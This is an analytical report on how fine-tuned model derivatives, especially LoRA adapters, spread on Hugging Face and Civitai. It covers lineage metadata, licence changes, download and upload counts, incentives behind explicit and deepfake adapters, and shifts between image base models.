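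Uploaders also name different copies of the same model as the parent. Mubin1917's *lamini docs LoRA adapter* lists as its parent a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct made by Unsloth, a company that produces fine-tuning software, so a count of adapters attached directly to Meta's repository would miss it. Following the links further might still recover the connection, since another Unsloth copy, *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*, names Meta's model as its base. These single examples can't show how common each error is, and they are in addition to the wrong base labels that Aharon and colleagues found in their audit of adapters.

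### What the family trees show

In the largest study of these records, Laufer and colleagues asked whether related models resemble each other, as related animals do. They counted the terms in each model's metadata, gave less weight to terms that appear almost everywhere, and compared the resulting lists of numbers. Models from the same family had much more similar metadata than models picked at random.

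On average, however, siblings were more alike than a parent and its child. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. If every child changed a random tenth of its parent's tags, each child would share 90% of its tags with the parent but only about 81% with a sibling. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes are directed, meaning children of the same parent tend to change in the same ways.

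This finding is based on descriptions of models, not their weights or outputs, so it doesn't show that siblings behave alike or that a trait has passed between them. The team also left adapters, merges and quantised versions out of this part of the study. Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from training software. Many programs write metadata automatically when someone uploads a model, so two people who use the same program will end up with some of the same tags. About 30% of derivative models have a page containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

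Licences also tended to become more permissive from parent to child. The child's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of 320,065 parent-child links. Of these changes, 84% followed a single ordering that runs roughly from restrictive company licences, such as Gemma's and Llama's, to permissive ones, such as Apache 2.0. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement and its restrictions on use, yet the licences that most often replaced it were Apache and MIT, which contain no such restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness would also produce some of this pattern.

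Mubin1917's Llama adapter has an Apache 2.0 licence, although Meta released the base model under its own terms. An adapter file contains none of the base model's weights, so its maker can at least argue for a separate licence. That argument is much weaker for a merged checkpoint, which contains Meta's weights with the adapter's changes added. A set of course notes, *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), tells beginners to release an adapter by default and to publish a merged model only where the base model's licence permits redistribution.

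The model with the most recorded children on the Hub was FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-weight image model from Black Forest Labs. Almost all of its children are adapters.

### Counts of uploads

The table compares FLUX.1-dev with Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, one of the most widely adapted language models. The counts come from Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1-dev*, from *Milestone for Flux.1 Dev*, a post marking the model's 10,000th public adapter, and from the pages of individual derivatives. Each derivative's page shows how many other models derive from the same parent in the same way. A dash means no count is available for that date.

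| Parent model and date | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Merges | Quantised versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, 19 October 2024 | 6,168 | 214 | 2 | 13 |
| FLUX.1-dev, 14 April 2025 | over 10,000 | 266 | 4 | 19 |
| FLUX.1-dev, 11 July 2026 | – | – | – | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, 17 March 2025 | – | – | – | 302 |
| Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, 2 July 2026 | – | 2,831 | – | – |

In April 2025, adapters made up about 97% of the models recorded as derived from FLUX.1-dev. At about the same time, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct had roughly sixteen times as many quantised versions as FLUX.1-dev. By July 2026, the Llama model had more than ten times as many fine-tunes as FLUX.1-dev had in April 2025. The two models are similar in size, so the storage needed for a full checkpoint can't explain most of the difference.

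Language-model users publish adapters in large numbers, but without a full count of those uploaded for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, we can't tell whether they outnumber the model's 2,831 fine-tunes. Liu and colleagues gathered 958 usable LoRAs for the model after discarding others, and their search may have missed adapters that name a copy of it, such as Unsloth's. They collected 1,956 for the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

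Upload counts are also a poor guide to how many people make a given choice. DomainInsAdap, for instance, published a separate Llama 3.1 8B repository for each pass through its training data, so a single training run appears in the list five times.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts language-model derivatives more broadly, but its total pools adapters with fine-tunes, so it can't show which are more common. It tracks about 1,500 language models and everything that names one of them as its base, to measure which companies' models developers build on. The share of new derivatives built on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's share fell to 11%. The count excludes image models, derivatives with five or fewer downloads, and re-uploads in GGUF and MLX, two formats for running models on personal computers. Those exclusions suit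 the report's purpose, but they remove the image models and many of the quantised files that a comparison of adapters and full weights would need.

### Counts of downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* covers all kinds of models and measures use by downloads, counting at most one download per user per day. Trained annotators recorded how each of the most popular models was made. The table gives the percentage of downloads for models made with each method, and a model can count toward more than one row. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is the general name for LoRA and similar techniques.

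| Method | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | January to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | 0.7 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Quantisation | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 12.2 |
| Merging | 0.0 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Models made by merging several others evidently make up a small share of downloads, and that share has shrunk since 2023. Quantisation has grown fastest. The row for parameter-efficient fine-tuning is harder to interpret because the annotators recorded how developers trained a model, not how they packaged it. That row would include both LoRAs merged into full checkpoints and separate LoRA files.

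The annotated sample consists of each week's 200 most downloaded models, 2,875 in total, which account for about half of all downloads. It leaves out most adapters because a typical adapter has few users. Ten thousand FLUX.1-dev adapters with a hundred downloads each would total a million downloads, but none would be in the sample.

The same study breaks downloads down by the steps that led from an original model to a derivative. In the first step, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 21% of downloads, further pre-training for 16% and quantisation for 4%. In the second, further pre-training accounts for 7%, parameter-efficient fine-tuning for 5% and ordinary fine-tuning for 4%. These second-step figures add up to 16%, which seems inconsistent with the study's statement that models with two or more derivations receive 7% of downloads. They are more reliable as a ranking than as exact shares,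 and they also cover all kinds of models, not just language models.

Download shares by publisher show the contrast more clearly. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, 16.4% of downloads went to lmstudio-community, the most successful redistributor, which converts other developers' models into formats that run more efficiently and publishes them as complete files. Another 3.4% went to strangerzonehf, a maker of image adapters that published the 10,000th adapter for FLUX.1-dev. That was close to the 4.6% that went to the own repositories of Qwen, one of the largest language-model developers.

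Download counts treat the two forms differently, though. Trying five adapters means downloading five small files and one base model, while trying five merged checkpoints means downloading five complete models. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* had 1.57 million downloads in the month before 26 July 2026, and FLUX.1-dev had about 620,000, according to Black Forest Labs. Neither count separates out the people who wanted the base to run adapters on it. Lambert and Brand add that automated testing inflates the counts for small models, while a company that copies a model to its own servers may count only once.

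The counts suggest that people tend to use complete, often quantised files for language models and separate adapters for image models. They don't establish that most language-model users who train a LoRA merge it before publishing.

### Possible reasons for the difference

The best-supported explanation is that many people run language models on their own computers from a single quantised file. Hugging Face advises developers to offer such files in a separate repository for users with limited hardware, and the growth in downloads of quantised models suggests strong demand. A developer can reach these users with a LoRA by merging it and quantising the result into one file that needs no further setup. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* gives "convenient one-file deployment" as the reason to publish a merged model.

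This convenience requires more storage. Basecompute's 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct is 4.2 GB, so ten merged variants would need 42 GB, compared with about 5 GB for one copy and ten rank-16 adapters. Users evidently accept large files, but that doesn't prove that local programs can't load adapters separately. Many quantised files, including alamios's, are also plain conversions of the original model, so we can't infer much from their popularity about how many contain a merged LoRA.

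Servers don't require merging either. FriendliAI's *llama 3.1 8b baseline*, the page for a LoRA made by the developer chloeli, gives instructions for using the adapter merged or unmerged. The first set loads the base model and the adapter, merges them with a single command and saves a full checkpoint. The second uses vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, to load the base model and apply the adapter when a request arrives. Developers may still choose to merge because it is easy.

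Tools for merging several models are a weaker explanation. They combine complete sets of weights and output a full checkpoint, so heavy use of them would add many full checkpoints to the Hub. Hugging Face's example of a merge combines two language models derived from Mistral-7B. But Laufer and colleagues found that merges were much rarer than other kinds of derivative, and merges received only 1.3% of downloads in the 2025 sample. Merging tools could have encouraged a habit of publishing full weights, particularly in 2023, but the counts don't show that they did.

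Leaderboards might also favour complete models. Public rankings usually score a named model, and Hugging Face lets uploaders record such scores on the model's page. An adapter can be scored only in combination with a particular base model, so a developer who wants a place in a ranking might merge first. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence here that rankings excluded adapters or that developers merged for this reason. A ranking could list an adapter together with its base.

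Prompts may reduce the demand for language-model adapters. A user can ask an instruction-tuned model to adopt a persona or write in a certain style, but it is harder to describe an unfamiliar drawing style or a particular face to an image model. Huang and colleagues' experiments give some support for this on tasks, since five examples in the prompt beat a combination of shared adapters. None of the studies discussed here compared prompts with adapters for persona or style. Even if prompts are a good substitute, that would explain why people train fewer adapters, but not why someone who had trained one would merge it.

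For image models, the corresponding explanation is that users combine several adapters and adjust the strength of each. Luo and colleagues, for example, combine a speed adapter with a style adapter at 0.8 of its strength. A merged checkpoint fixes the choice of adapters and their strengths. With 10,000 adapters there are about 50 million possible pairs, so publishing a checkpoint for each is impractical, but users can make any pair themselves from published adapters. The same arithmetic applies to language models, so the explanation depends on image users combining adapters more often, which the Hub's counts don't measure.

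The licence of FLUX.1-dev could also push its users towards adapters, though it probably isn't the main obstacle to publishing full weights. Black Forest Labs doesn't allow commercial use of the model and makes people accept its conditions before they can download it, so a developer may be wary of publishing a full derivative. But the same fear should have discouraged complete quantised copies, and there are 72 of them. One, labuji's *FLUX.1-dev-gguf*, notes that the original terms still apply.

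Some adapter use may be missing from the Hub because companies keep their adapters private. LoRA was designed partly for serving many customised versions of one model, and vLLM supports this. A company that serves models this way doesn't need to publish its adapters or merge them. How common this is remains unknown, because private adapters leave no public record. If it is widespread, public counts understate the use of language-model adapters and exaggerate the difference from image models.

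### Tracing an adapter after merging

Merging affects people who want to remove an adapter or receive credit for it. Downloads of a merged checkpoint don't add to the adapter's own count. The uploader can list the adapter as one of the checkpoint's parents but doesn't have to. In some calculations, *Economies of Open Intelligence* credits a base model with the downloads of its derivatives. That method gives an unlisted adapter no credit, however much it contributed.

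A model's written description becomes less useful with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's page was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that some recorded lineages run to nearly 40 generations. A note about a merged adapter on an early model's page could easily be missing from its descendants' pages.

Deleting the original adapter doesn't change the checkpoints that contain it, just as deleting a likeness adapter doesn't remove copies that people have re-uploaded elsewhere. Someone who still has the adapter and knows the strength s used in the merge can subtract sBA from a single checkpoint. Apart from rounding, this leaves W + F, where F is the checkpoint's other fine-tuning. If a later developer trained the merged checkpoint further, adding a change G, the subtraction leaves W + F + G. G may have reinforced the adapter's trait or come to depend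 on it, so the subtraction might leave part of the trait in place or damage the model.

An investigator can trace where an adapter has gone by looking for family relationships in models' weights. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same base and change its weights by the same total amount, f, in unrelated directions. Each fine-tune is then at distance f from the base and, by the Pythagorean theorem, about 1.41f from the other, so both are closer to the base than to each other. The siblings would be closer to each other only if their changes pointed largely the same way, with a cosine above 0.5. Laufer and colleagues found the reverse pattern in the metadata, which illustrates why similar tags aren't a substitute for comparing weights.

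Linking each checkpoint to its nearest neighbours produces a family tree, but distances alone don't show which model came first. Laufer and colleagues mention earlier work in which models with larger weights tended to be higher up the tree, which could indicate the order. The paper they cite for this is about how diffusion models reflect the structure of data, so the claim needs checking. They also cite a map of 1.1 million Hugging Face models by Horwitz and colleagues, who drew ancestry graphs for some families.

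A reliable tree would make merged adapters much easier to spot. Subtracting the original base from the checkpoint gives F + sBA, and the other fine-tuning, F, hides the adapter. But if the fine-tuned model W + F is also public, it will probably be the checkpoint's nearest relative, and subtracting it leaves only sBA. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a difference of rank 16 would be a strong sign of a merged LoRA.

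If W + F isn't public, an investigator who suspects a particular adapter can test for it directly. Call the checkpoint's difference from the base D. Multiply D and BA entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared entries of BA. If D = F + sBA, the result is

s + (sum of F × BA) / (sum of BA × BA)

The second term is an error that depends on how far F points in the adapter's direction. In a matrix of 16.8 million values, a random F would typically have a cosine of about 1/4,096 with the adapter. Even if F were ten times as large as the adapter's change, the typical error would be about 0.25% of s. Rounding from quantisation would mostly add noise.

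Real fine-tuning isn't random, so two changes made for similar purposes may overlap far more than this. An investigator would need to run the same test with unrelated adapters, and with independently trained adapters for the same trait, to see what results occur by chance. The test also requires the adapter file, so a hub that deletes a harmful adapter would have to keep a private copy to search for it in merged checkpoints.

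## Civitai: how downloads, bounties and creator pay decide which adapters multiply

Nearly all models uploaded to Civitai are adapters. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected the records of 231,252 models published there by January 2025, of which 221,304 were adapters and the other 9,948 were complete checkpoints. The site shows how often people download and like each model, and it pays some creators when others use their work. Creators can therefore see which adapters succeed, and some have a financial reason to imitate them.

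### From a hobby project to a marketplace

Justin Maier, a developer in Boise, Idaho, started Civitai as a "passion project" for people who made and shared Stable Diffusion models and images (Goldman, *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*). Wagner and Cetinic's records begin in late November 2022. A year later the site had ten million unique visitors a month (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*). By November 2024 it had about three million registered users and had raised over $5 million from investors including Andreessen Horowitz (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026, *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*).

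Every model or adapter has a page where the creator describes it, adds tags and shows sample images. Other users download it, rate it from 0 to 5 and leave comments. An image's page can list the prompt, the settings, and the models and adapters that produced it, so someone who likes the image can find the adapter and reuse the same prompt and settings. Users can follow creators, whose profiles often link to outside payment sites such as Patreon.

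People without suitable hardware can generate images and train LoRAs on Civitai. They pay with Buzz, the site's currency, which costs $1 per 1,000. The two main kinds are Blue and Yellow. According to Civitai, the site uses a person's Blue Buzz first when they generate images or train a LoRA, but only Yellow Buzz counts towards cash payments to creators.

### How Civitai pays creators

Creators can earn Buzz when other people use their adapters on the site. Civitai's *Creator Compensation* announced that 25% of the Buzz spent on the image generator would go to the creators of the models and adapters involved. If users spend 4,000 Buzz, or $4, the creators receive 1,000 Buzz between them. Users can add a tip, which the generator sets at 25% by default. An adapter that someone downloads and runs at home earns its creator nothing under this rule.

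In the same announcement, Civitai promised a new version of early access, which lets creators charge for a model for a limited time before it becomes free.

Creators turn Buzz into money through the Creator Program. To join, they need a Civitai membership and a high enough Creator Score, which depends on their "engagement and activity", according to Civitai's *Creator Program v2 TOS*. Each month Civitai sets aside part of the previous month's revenue as a pool. Members "bank" Yellow Buzz to claim a share:

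payment = pool × (Buzz the creator banked ÷ Buzz all creators banked)

In Civitai's example, a creator who banks 2% of the total Buzz receives $700 from a pool of $35,000. A creator's income therefore depends on how much everyone else banks. If creators bank 35 million Buzz in total, each 1,000 Buzz pays one dollar. If they bank 70 million and the pool stays the same, 1,000 Buzz pays 50 cents. Since creators compete for a fixed sum each month, they have a reason to make whatever earns the most Buzz. The terms forbid bots and forbid creators from coordinating their banking.

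These rules come from copies of Civitai's posts on unofficial mirror sites. The company has already replaced one version of the programme with another, so the rates in late 2026 may differ.

### Measuring selection

Selection occurs when people copy, imitate or use some adapters more than others because of their traits. Copying and use both involve the original file, but a maker who imitates an adapter might never download it. They might notice that a certain look is popular and train a new adapter to produce it. The new adapter can still be called a successor of the old one because it carries on the same trait.

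Suppose a hypothetical site has 100 adapters, 20 of which produce pictures with glossy skin. Each of those 20 inspires three successors, while each of the other 80 inspires one. If every successor resembles the adapter that inspired it, 60 of the 140 successors produce glossy skin. The trait's share has risen from 20% of the original adapters to about 43% of their successors.

The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, divides such a change into two parts. Let z be 1 for an adapter with the trait and 0 for an adapter without it, and let w be the number of successors it inspires. Let d be the share of those successors that have the trait, minus the adapter's own z. Then

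change in the trait's share = [Cov(w, z) + average of (w × d)] ÷ average of w

Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive when adapters with the trait inspire more successors than adapters without it. It equals the average of w × z minus the product of the two separate averages. In the example:

- The average of w is (20 × 3 + 80 × 1)/100 = 1.4.
- The average of z is 0.2.
- The average of w × z is (20 × 3)/100 = 0.6.
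- The covariance is 0.6 − 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.32.

Every successor resembles its model, so d is always zero and the second part is zero too. The change is 0.32/1.4, or about 0.229, which raises the share from 20% to 42.9%, as before.

The second part matters when successors differ from the adapters that inspired them. Suppose instead that glossy and non-glossy adapters both inspire 1.4 successors on average, so the covariance is zero. If two-sevenths of the successors of non-glossy adapters are glossy, perhaps because a popular training program tends to produce that look, the share again reaches 43%, this time without any selection. A rise in a trait's share therefore doesn't show by itself that people preferred it.

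A positive covariance doesn't show that the trait caused the success. Glossy adapters, for example, might do well because skilled or famous creators make them. The equation also assumes that every new adapter has a predecessor, so adapters that weren't modeled on an earlier one would need a separate term.

### Which adapters people use

Wei and colleagues collected data on all 87,042 models on Civitai up to 15 December 2023, along with 2.7 million images. About 84% of the models were LoRAs or close variants. They used ChatGPT to sort the 500 most common model tags and the 500 most common image tags into themes, then corrected the results by hand. They classed 17% of the models and 72% of the images as "not safe for work" (NSFW), meaning sexual or other adult content. The tags they counted as NSFW range from "porn" to "sexy" and "sexy attire", so the category includes fairly mild material.

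NSFW models were more popular than other models by every measure in the table, which shows how many times as much attention they received. The last column gives the same comparison for images.

| Measure | NSFW models compared with others | NSFW images compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads (models) or views (images) | 3.32 | 1.18 |
| Favourites | 3.22 | 1.63 |
| Tips | 1.92 | 1.53 |

If the first figure compares average downloads, the 17% of models with NSFW tags received about 40% of all downloads. In Price equation terms, downloads had a clear positive covariance with NSFW content. The data don't show whether those models also inspired more successors, because Civitai records which adapters produced an image but not which adapters inspired others.

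According to Wei and colleagues, 37% of the NSFW images came from models that weren't built for explicit content but that users had prompted for it. NSFW content was also more common among people who posted images than among those who posted models. Of the people who had posted at least three images, 95% had posted at least one that was NSFW, while more than 58% of those who had posted at least three models had made no NSFW models or models of real people.

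The team also classed 24% of models and 33% of images as deepfakes, meaning depictions of real people. These figures are less reliable because the tags they counted include "realism" for models and "realistic" for images, which could describe a picture of an invented person. Wagner and Cetinic instead used Civitai's own marker for real people and found it on 33,804 adapters, or 15%. The two teams measured different things, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that likeness adapters had become less common.

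Models with deepfake tags were only slightly more likely than others to have NSFW tags as well (the correlation was 0.17, where 1 would mean the two always went together). This correlation is a poor guide to what people can make with the models, because a user can combine a model of a celebrity with a pornographic one, as *Moderating Model Marketplaces* points out. Civitai's rules prohibited the result.

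### The prominence of creators

Wei and colleagues then compared the follower networks of creators who had shared at least three NSFW or deepfake models with those of creators who hadn't. The first group's median follower count was 1.5 times as high. Its median betweenness, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two other users, was 2.6 times as high. For people who had shared at least three NSFW or deepfake images, the median follower count was six times as high.

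The team also compared PageRank scores, which give more weight to followers who have many followers themselves. The difference for model creators was only 0.3%, which only weakly supports the team's suggestion that they connect with more influential users.

The comparison may be biased, because a person needs at least three uploads to enter the first group, and people who upload a lot tend to attract followers whatever they make. Comparing creators with equal numbers of uploads would be fairer. The data also come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether abusive content brought creators an audience or whether creators who already had an audience began to post it.

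A creator's prominence could still affect which adapters spread. If newcomers imitate the creators they follow, an adapter from a well-connected creator will inspire more successors than the same file from an unknown one. None of the studies discussed here measured this on Civitai.

### Two years of images

Wagner and Cetinic examined 40.6 million images and found that the NSFW share of newly posted images rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Their data run a year longer than Wei and colleagues'.

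The 80% figure also depends on how NSFW is defined. Civitai rates images PG, PG-13, R, X or XXX, and its PG-13 level covers revealing clothing and light gore. When Wagner and Cetinic compare images of women and men, they count everything above PG as NSFW. If the 80% uses the same rule, it includes many pictures that contain no nudity. Software assigns many of the ratings, and Wagner and Cetinic note that such software wrongly flags images of women more often than images of men. These errors could inflate the NSFW share, but they would explain a doubling only if the software or the mix of subjects had also changed.

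In a sample of about 40,000 images, a classifier also identified 6.2 women for every man. It estimated the women's average age at 24 and the men's at 31, but these ages are rough because some of the images are partly cartoonish.

The 30 most downloaded adapters are more varied than the images. Judging by their names, six are about nudity or sex. Wagner and Cetinic emphasise the pornographic ones, including *Nudify XL: Better Bodies*, which had 363,060 downloads. Ten of the 30 are negative embeddings, small learned prompt terms that steer a model away from faults such as badly drawn hands. One of these, *EasyNegative*, ranked first with 594,253 downloads, and a tool for adjusting the amount of detail ranked third.

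General tools have an advantage in such a ranking because people can use them in almost any picture. People may make few new ones, though, since a user needs only one or two good ones. Someone who wants particular characters needs a different adapter for each, which may help explain why about half of all models on the site have the tag "character". Download totals also favour older adapters, and most of the 30 were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old base model.

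Some of the sexual content comes from the checkpoints that people run adapters on. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded checkpoints the single-word prompts "woman" and "man". Most of the women appeared nude, while many of the men wore professional clothes. The contrast was stronger than in the original Stable Diffusion models. The test was small and used only one random seed, but it suggests that a user who adds a neutral style adapter to a popular checkpoint may get nudity that the adapter was never trained to produce.

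Training software is another possible influence. Every training image for a LoRA needs a caption, and many makers let a program write it. Wagner and Cetinic looked for traces of these programs in the 40,000 most downloaded models and could identify the program for about 11,000. More than 70% of adapters matched the vocabulary of Danbooru, an anime image site with many sexual tags, while only 14% matched CLIP Interrogator, whose vocabulary has no explicitly sexual terms.

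About half the models with readable captions had at least one tag from Danbooru's "sex" category. The tags may describe explicit pictures that makers chose for training, or the captioning software may have introduced sexual content. If the software introduced it, that would be a change between an adapter and its successors, which belongs in the second part of the Price equation. Someone could test this by training adapters on the same pictures with each captioning program and comparing the results.

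### What people request through bounties

Bounties show demand that downloads miss, because users post them for things that don't exist yet or that they can't make themselves. A requester describes a model, adapter or image, usually adds example pictures, and offers Buzz for the best entry. Soon after the feature appeared in late 2023, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many requests were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one was for a private person with no significant public presence online.

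Ghosh and colleagues analysed 4,847 bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. Requesters had awarded the prize for 84.1% of them, 14.4% had expired, and the rest were still open. The most common requests were for LoRAs (2,936) and images (1,450). Most bounties were therefore for a reusable tool, which can keep producing the requested trait long after the bounty closes.

The share of explicit requests depends on the measure.

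| What counts as explicit | Share of bounties |
|---|---|
| At least one example image that Civitai rates R, X or XXX | 43% |
| At least one example image that Civitai rates XXX | 17% |
| An image rated R or above, or an explicit request in the text | 48% |
| At least one image that OpenAI's moderation software flags as sexual | 23% of bounties with images |

The 43% includes some requests that aren't sexual, because Civitai's R rating also covers graphic violence. It leaves out requests that asked for explicit content in words but had mild pictures attached. To find these, the team had GPT-4.1 read the remaining bounties, which raised the total to 48%. The weekly share grew over the period and passed half in September 2024.

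The team confirmed 323 requests for depictions of real people, or 6.7% of the total. Of these, 290 targeted women, 32 targeted men and one targeted a non-binary person. Only 24 were openly explicit. Both figures are probably too low. A person checked every request that GPT-4.1 flagged, which removed false positives but couldn't recover requests it had missed. For bounties with explicit images, GPT-4.1 received only the text, so it could miss a real person who appeared only in the pictures.

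Civitai displays a notice on some of these requests, reminding people that only non-sexual images and non-commercial use are allowed. Ghosh and colleagues found it on 85.6% of the non-explicit requests for real people and on 58.3% of the explicit ones. The explicit figure is based on only 24 requests, ten of which had no notice.

Requests were modestly concentrated among the most active users. The top fifth of requesters made 49% of explicit requests, 53% of other requests and 56% of requests for real people. Explicit requests were the least concentrated, which suggests that demand for explicit material came from many people rather than a few enthusiasts.

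### Do rewards cause the pattern or follow demand?

Wagner and Cetinic argue that Buzz and public rankings encourage creators to make sensational content. Civitai had a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models. Their argument is plausible because payments that rise with use give creators a reason to supply whatever people use most. But they didn't test whether creators would have made different adapters without the payments.

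Civitai's own figures suggest that Buzz affects how active people are on the site. After it began charging Buzz for image generation, Civitai reported 50% more new creators and 65% more posts, and credited the programme that lets people earn Buzz through activity. But this is a before-and-after comparison by a company with an interest in the result. Civitai also said it was dealing with bots that collected Buzz, and these could have produced some of the extra activity. Most importantly, the figures measure the amount of activity, not its content. Rewards could increase every kind of adapter equally without changing the share of explicit ones.

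Several findings suggest that demand already existed. Part of the rise in NSFW images came before bounties. Wagner and Cetinic found a share of 41% in January 2023, and they cite earlier work that put it at 56% in October. Users also prompted ordinary models for explicit images, which suggests that they wanted such content whether or not a special adapter existed for it.

Bounties are also too few to account directly for much of what creators upload. The number of models in the two large datasets grew by about 144,000 between December 2023 and January 2025. Bounties for LoRAs since the feature began total 2,936, about 2% of that increase. Some bounties attracted several entries, and creators may have treated them as hints about what would be popular, but most adapters must have had another origin.

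Tips were small as well. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) counted over 34,000 models tagged "celebrity" on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times and tipped their creators nearly 1.5 million Buzz, or about $1,500. That is about one dollar per 10,000 downloads, or four cents per model. Uploads of these models jumped in August 2024, when the base model FLUX.1 was released, so makers may have been responding to better technology.

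Wei and colleagues' ratios fit this account. NSFW models had 3.32 times as many downloads as other models but only 1.92 times as many tips, so they earned about 40% less in tips per download. A creator who cared only about tips would still have done better with an NSFW model, because the extra downloads more than offset the lower rate.

Low tips don't rule out a financial motive, because tips don't include creators' share of spending on the generator or whatever they earn on Patreon or similar sites. Followers and a high ranking are rewards too, and may matter more to a hobbyist than a few cents. Rewards and demand can also work together, since users' preferences decide which adapters earn Buzz, and earning Buzz encourages creators to make more of the same.

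Better evidence would come from rules that affected some creators and not others. Civitai's post on the Creator Program indicates that its generator did not support every checkpoint. Only adapters for supported checkpoints could earn a share of spending there, so a researcher could compare them with other adapters before and after the 25% rule began. Suppose, in another invented example, that the explicit share of new adapters rose from 30% to 42% among those that could earn Buzz and from 30% to 40% among the rest. The extra two points would be an estimate of the effect of pay, provided that both shares would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

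Researchers could also test the effect of pay by comparing creators just above and just below the minimum Creator Score. The two groups should be similar in most respects, but only those above the minimum can exchange Buzz for cash. If those creators then made noticeably more explicit adapters, pay would be a likely reason. Researchers would need scores and payment records that Civitai holds, and would have to check whether some creators had worked to get just over the minimum.

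Civitai could answer the question most directly by randomly varying the creators' share. The events of 2025 are a weaker test because the company lost card payments and banned adapters of real people in the same year, which makes the effects of the changes to money and content rules hard to separate.

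## Rival base models and the splitting of image adapters between them

An image adapter works well only on the base model its maker chose and on that model's close relatives, so its potential audience depends on which base people run. Image-model users have changed bases several times since 2022.

| Base model | Release | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | Further training of the original Stable Diffusion |
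| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | November 2022 | New training with a different text encoder |
| SDXL | July 2023 | New, larger design |
| Pony Diffusion V6 | January 2024 | Retrained SDXL |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | June 2024 | New design |
| FLUX.1 | August 2024 | New design from Black Forest Labs |
| Illustrious | September 2024 | Retrained SDXL |
| NoobAI | Late 2024 | Retrained Illustrious |
| Anima 1.0 | By May 2026 | Small model outside the SDXL family |

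### From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 980 million weights and makes images of 512 by 512 pixels (Park, Koh and colleagues, *Illustrious*, 2024). At two bytes per weight, it takes up about 2 GB, so it runs on modest home graphics cards. *LoRAShield* (2025) reports 1.2 million Civitai downloads for DreamShaper and 1.6 million for Realistic Vision, both fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. An adapter made for the original model can often work on both.

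Stable Diffusion 2.0 followed a month later and was unpopular. Its developer, Stability AI, had removed far more sexual images from the training data and replaced the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers. Users complained that the new version drew people badly and no longer responded to many artists' names. People had only just begun to make LoRAs for Stable Diffusion, so existing adapters can't have been the main reason users stayed with 1.5.

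SDXL makes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and follows prompts more accurately, an improvement Park and colleagues attribute to its second text encoder. It has 2.6 billion weights in the part that builds the image and 817 million in the text encoders, or about 7 GB. Users moved to it slowly. Fourteen months after its release, *MANTA* (2024), a study of automatic adapter selection, still described SDXL as a newer standard that had begun to take over. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most common base for LoRAs on Civitai.

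### Pony, Illustrious and NoobAI

Many users who did adopt SDXL ran a retrained version of it. Pony Diffusion V6 was one of the first of these versions to gain a large following. Its creator trained SDXL further on about 2.6 million images, according to Stable Diffusion Art's *Pony Diffusion v6 XL*. Proger33's *Pony Diffusion V6 XL* reproduces a description that advertises both ordinary and explicit images of humans and animal-like characters. More than half of new images on Civitai were already NSFW by then, so the training data probably accounts for much of Pony's appeal.

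Illustrious is a version of SDXL that the company Onoma AI retrained for anime. Its training pictures came from Danbooru, whose users tag them in detail with characters, artists and contents. Onoma AI trained version 0.1 on 7.5 million images for 20 passes, or 150 million images counting repeats. Animagine XL 3.1, an earlier anime version of SDXL, trained for 91,030 steps with 96 images each, or about 8.7 million images. Illustrious therefore processed about 17 times as many images, counting repeats for both.

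Park and colleagues also had adapter makers in mind. They chose not to tune the released models towards the pictures people rate most highly, because this narrows what a model can produce and makes later fine-tuning harder. They say the licence is non-commercial and rules out closed-source derivatives. Illustrious still became one of the most common bases for anime images, according to TechTactician's *8 Best Illustrious XL Anime Model Fine-Tunes Comparison*. Another group soon trained it further to make NoobAI.

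### Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux

When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 in June 2024, users quickly found that it often produced deformed bodies. Many blamed a lack of adult images in its training data. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* treats that explanation as unproven and notes that users could in principle train the model on such images themselves. Justin Maier, Civitai's founder, said the limits of a base model would not stop a community able to improve it.

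The licence was a bigger obstacle. Civitai had relied on the permissive licences of earlier Stable Diffusion models and did not trust the wording of the new one, so it temporarily banned models based on Stable Diffusion 3. Stability AI revised the licence in July, but Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 only a few weeks later.

Flux's 12 billion weights take up 24 GB at two bytes each. The largest consumer graphics cards of the time had only that much memory, so many people had to use quantised versions or rent a server. People still published more than 10,000 adapters for Flux on Hugging Face, despite its size and the ban on commercial use of the "dev" version. A restrictive licence doesn't seem to be enough to keep adapter makers away. Besides its restrictive licence, Stable Diffusion 3 had poor image quality, and a strong competitor arrived before its developer had repaired its reputation.

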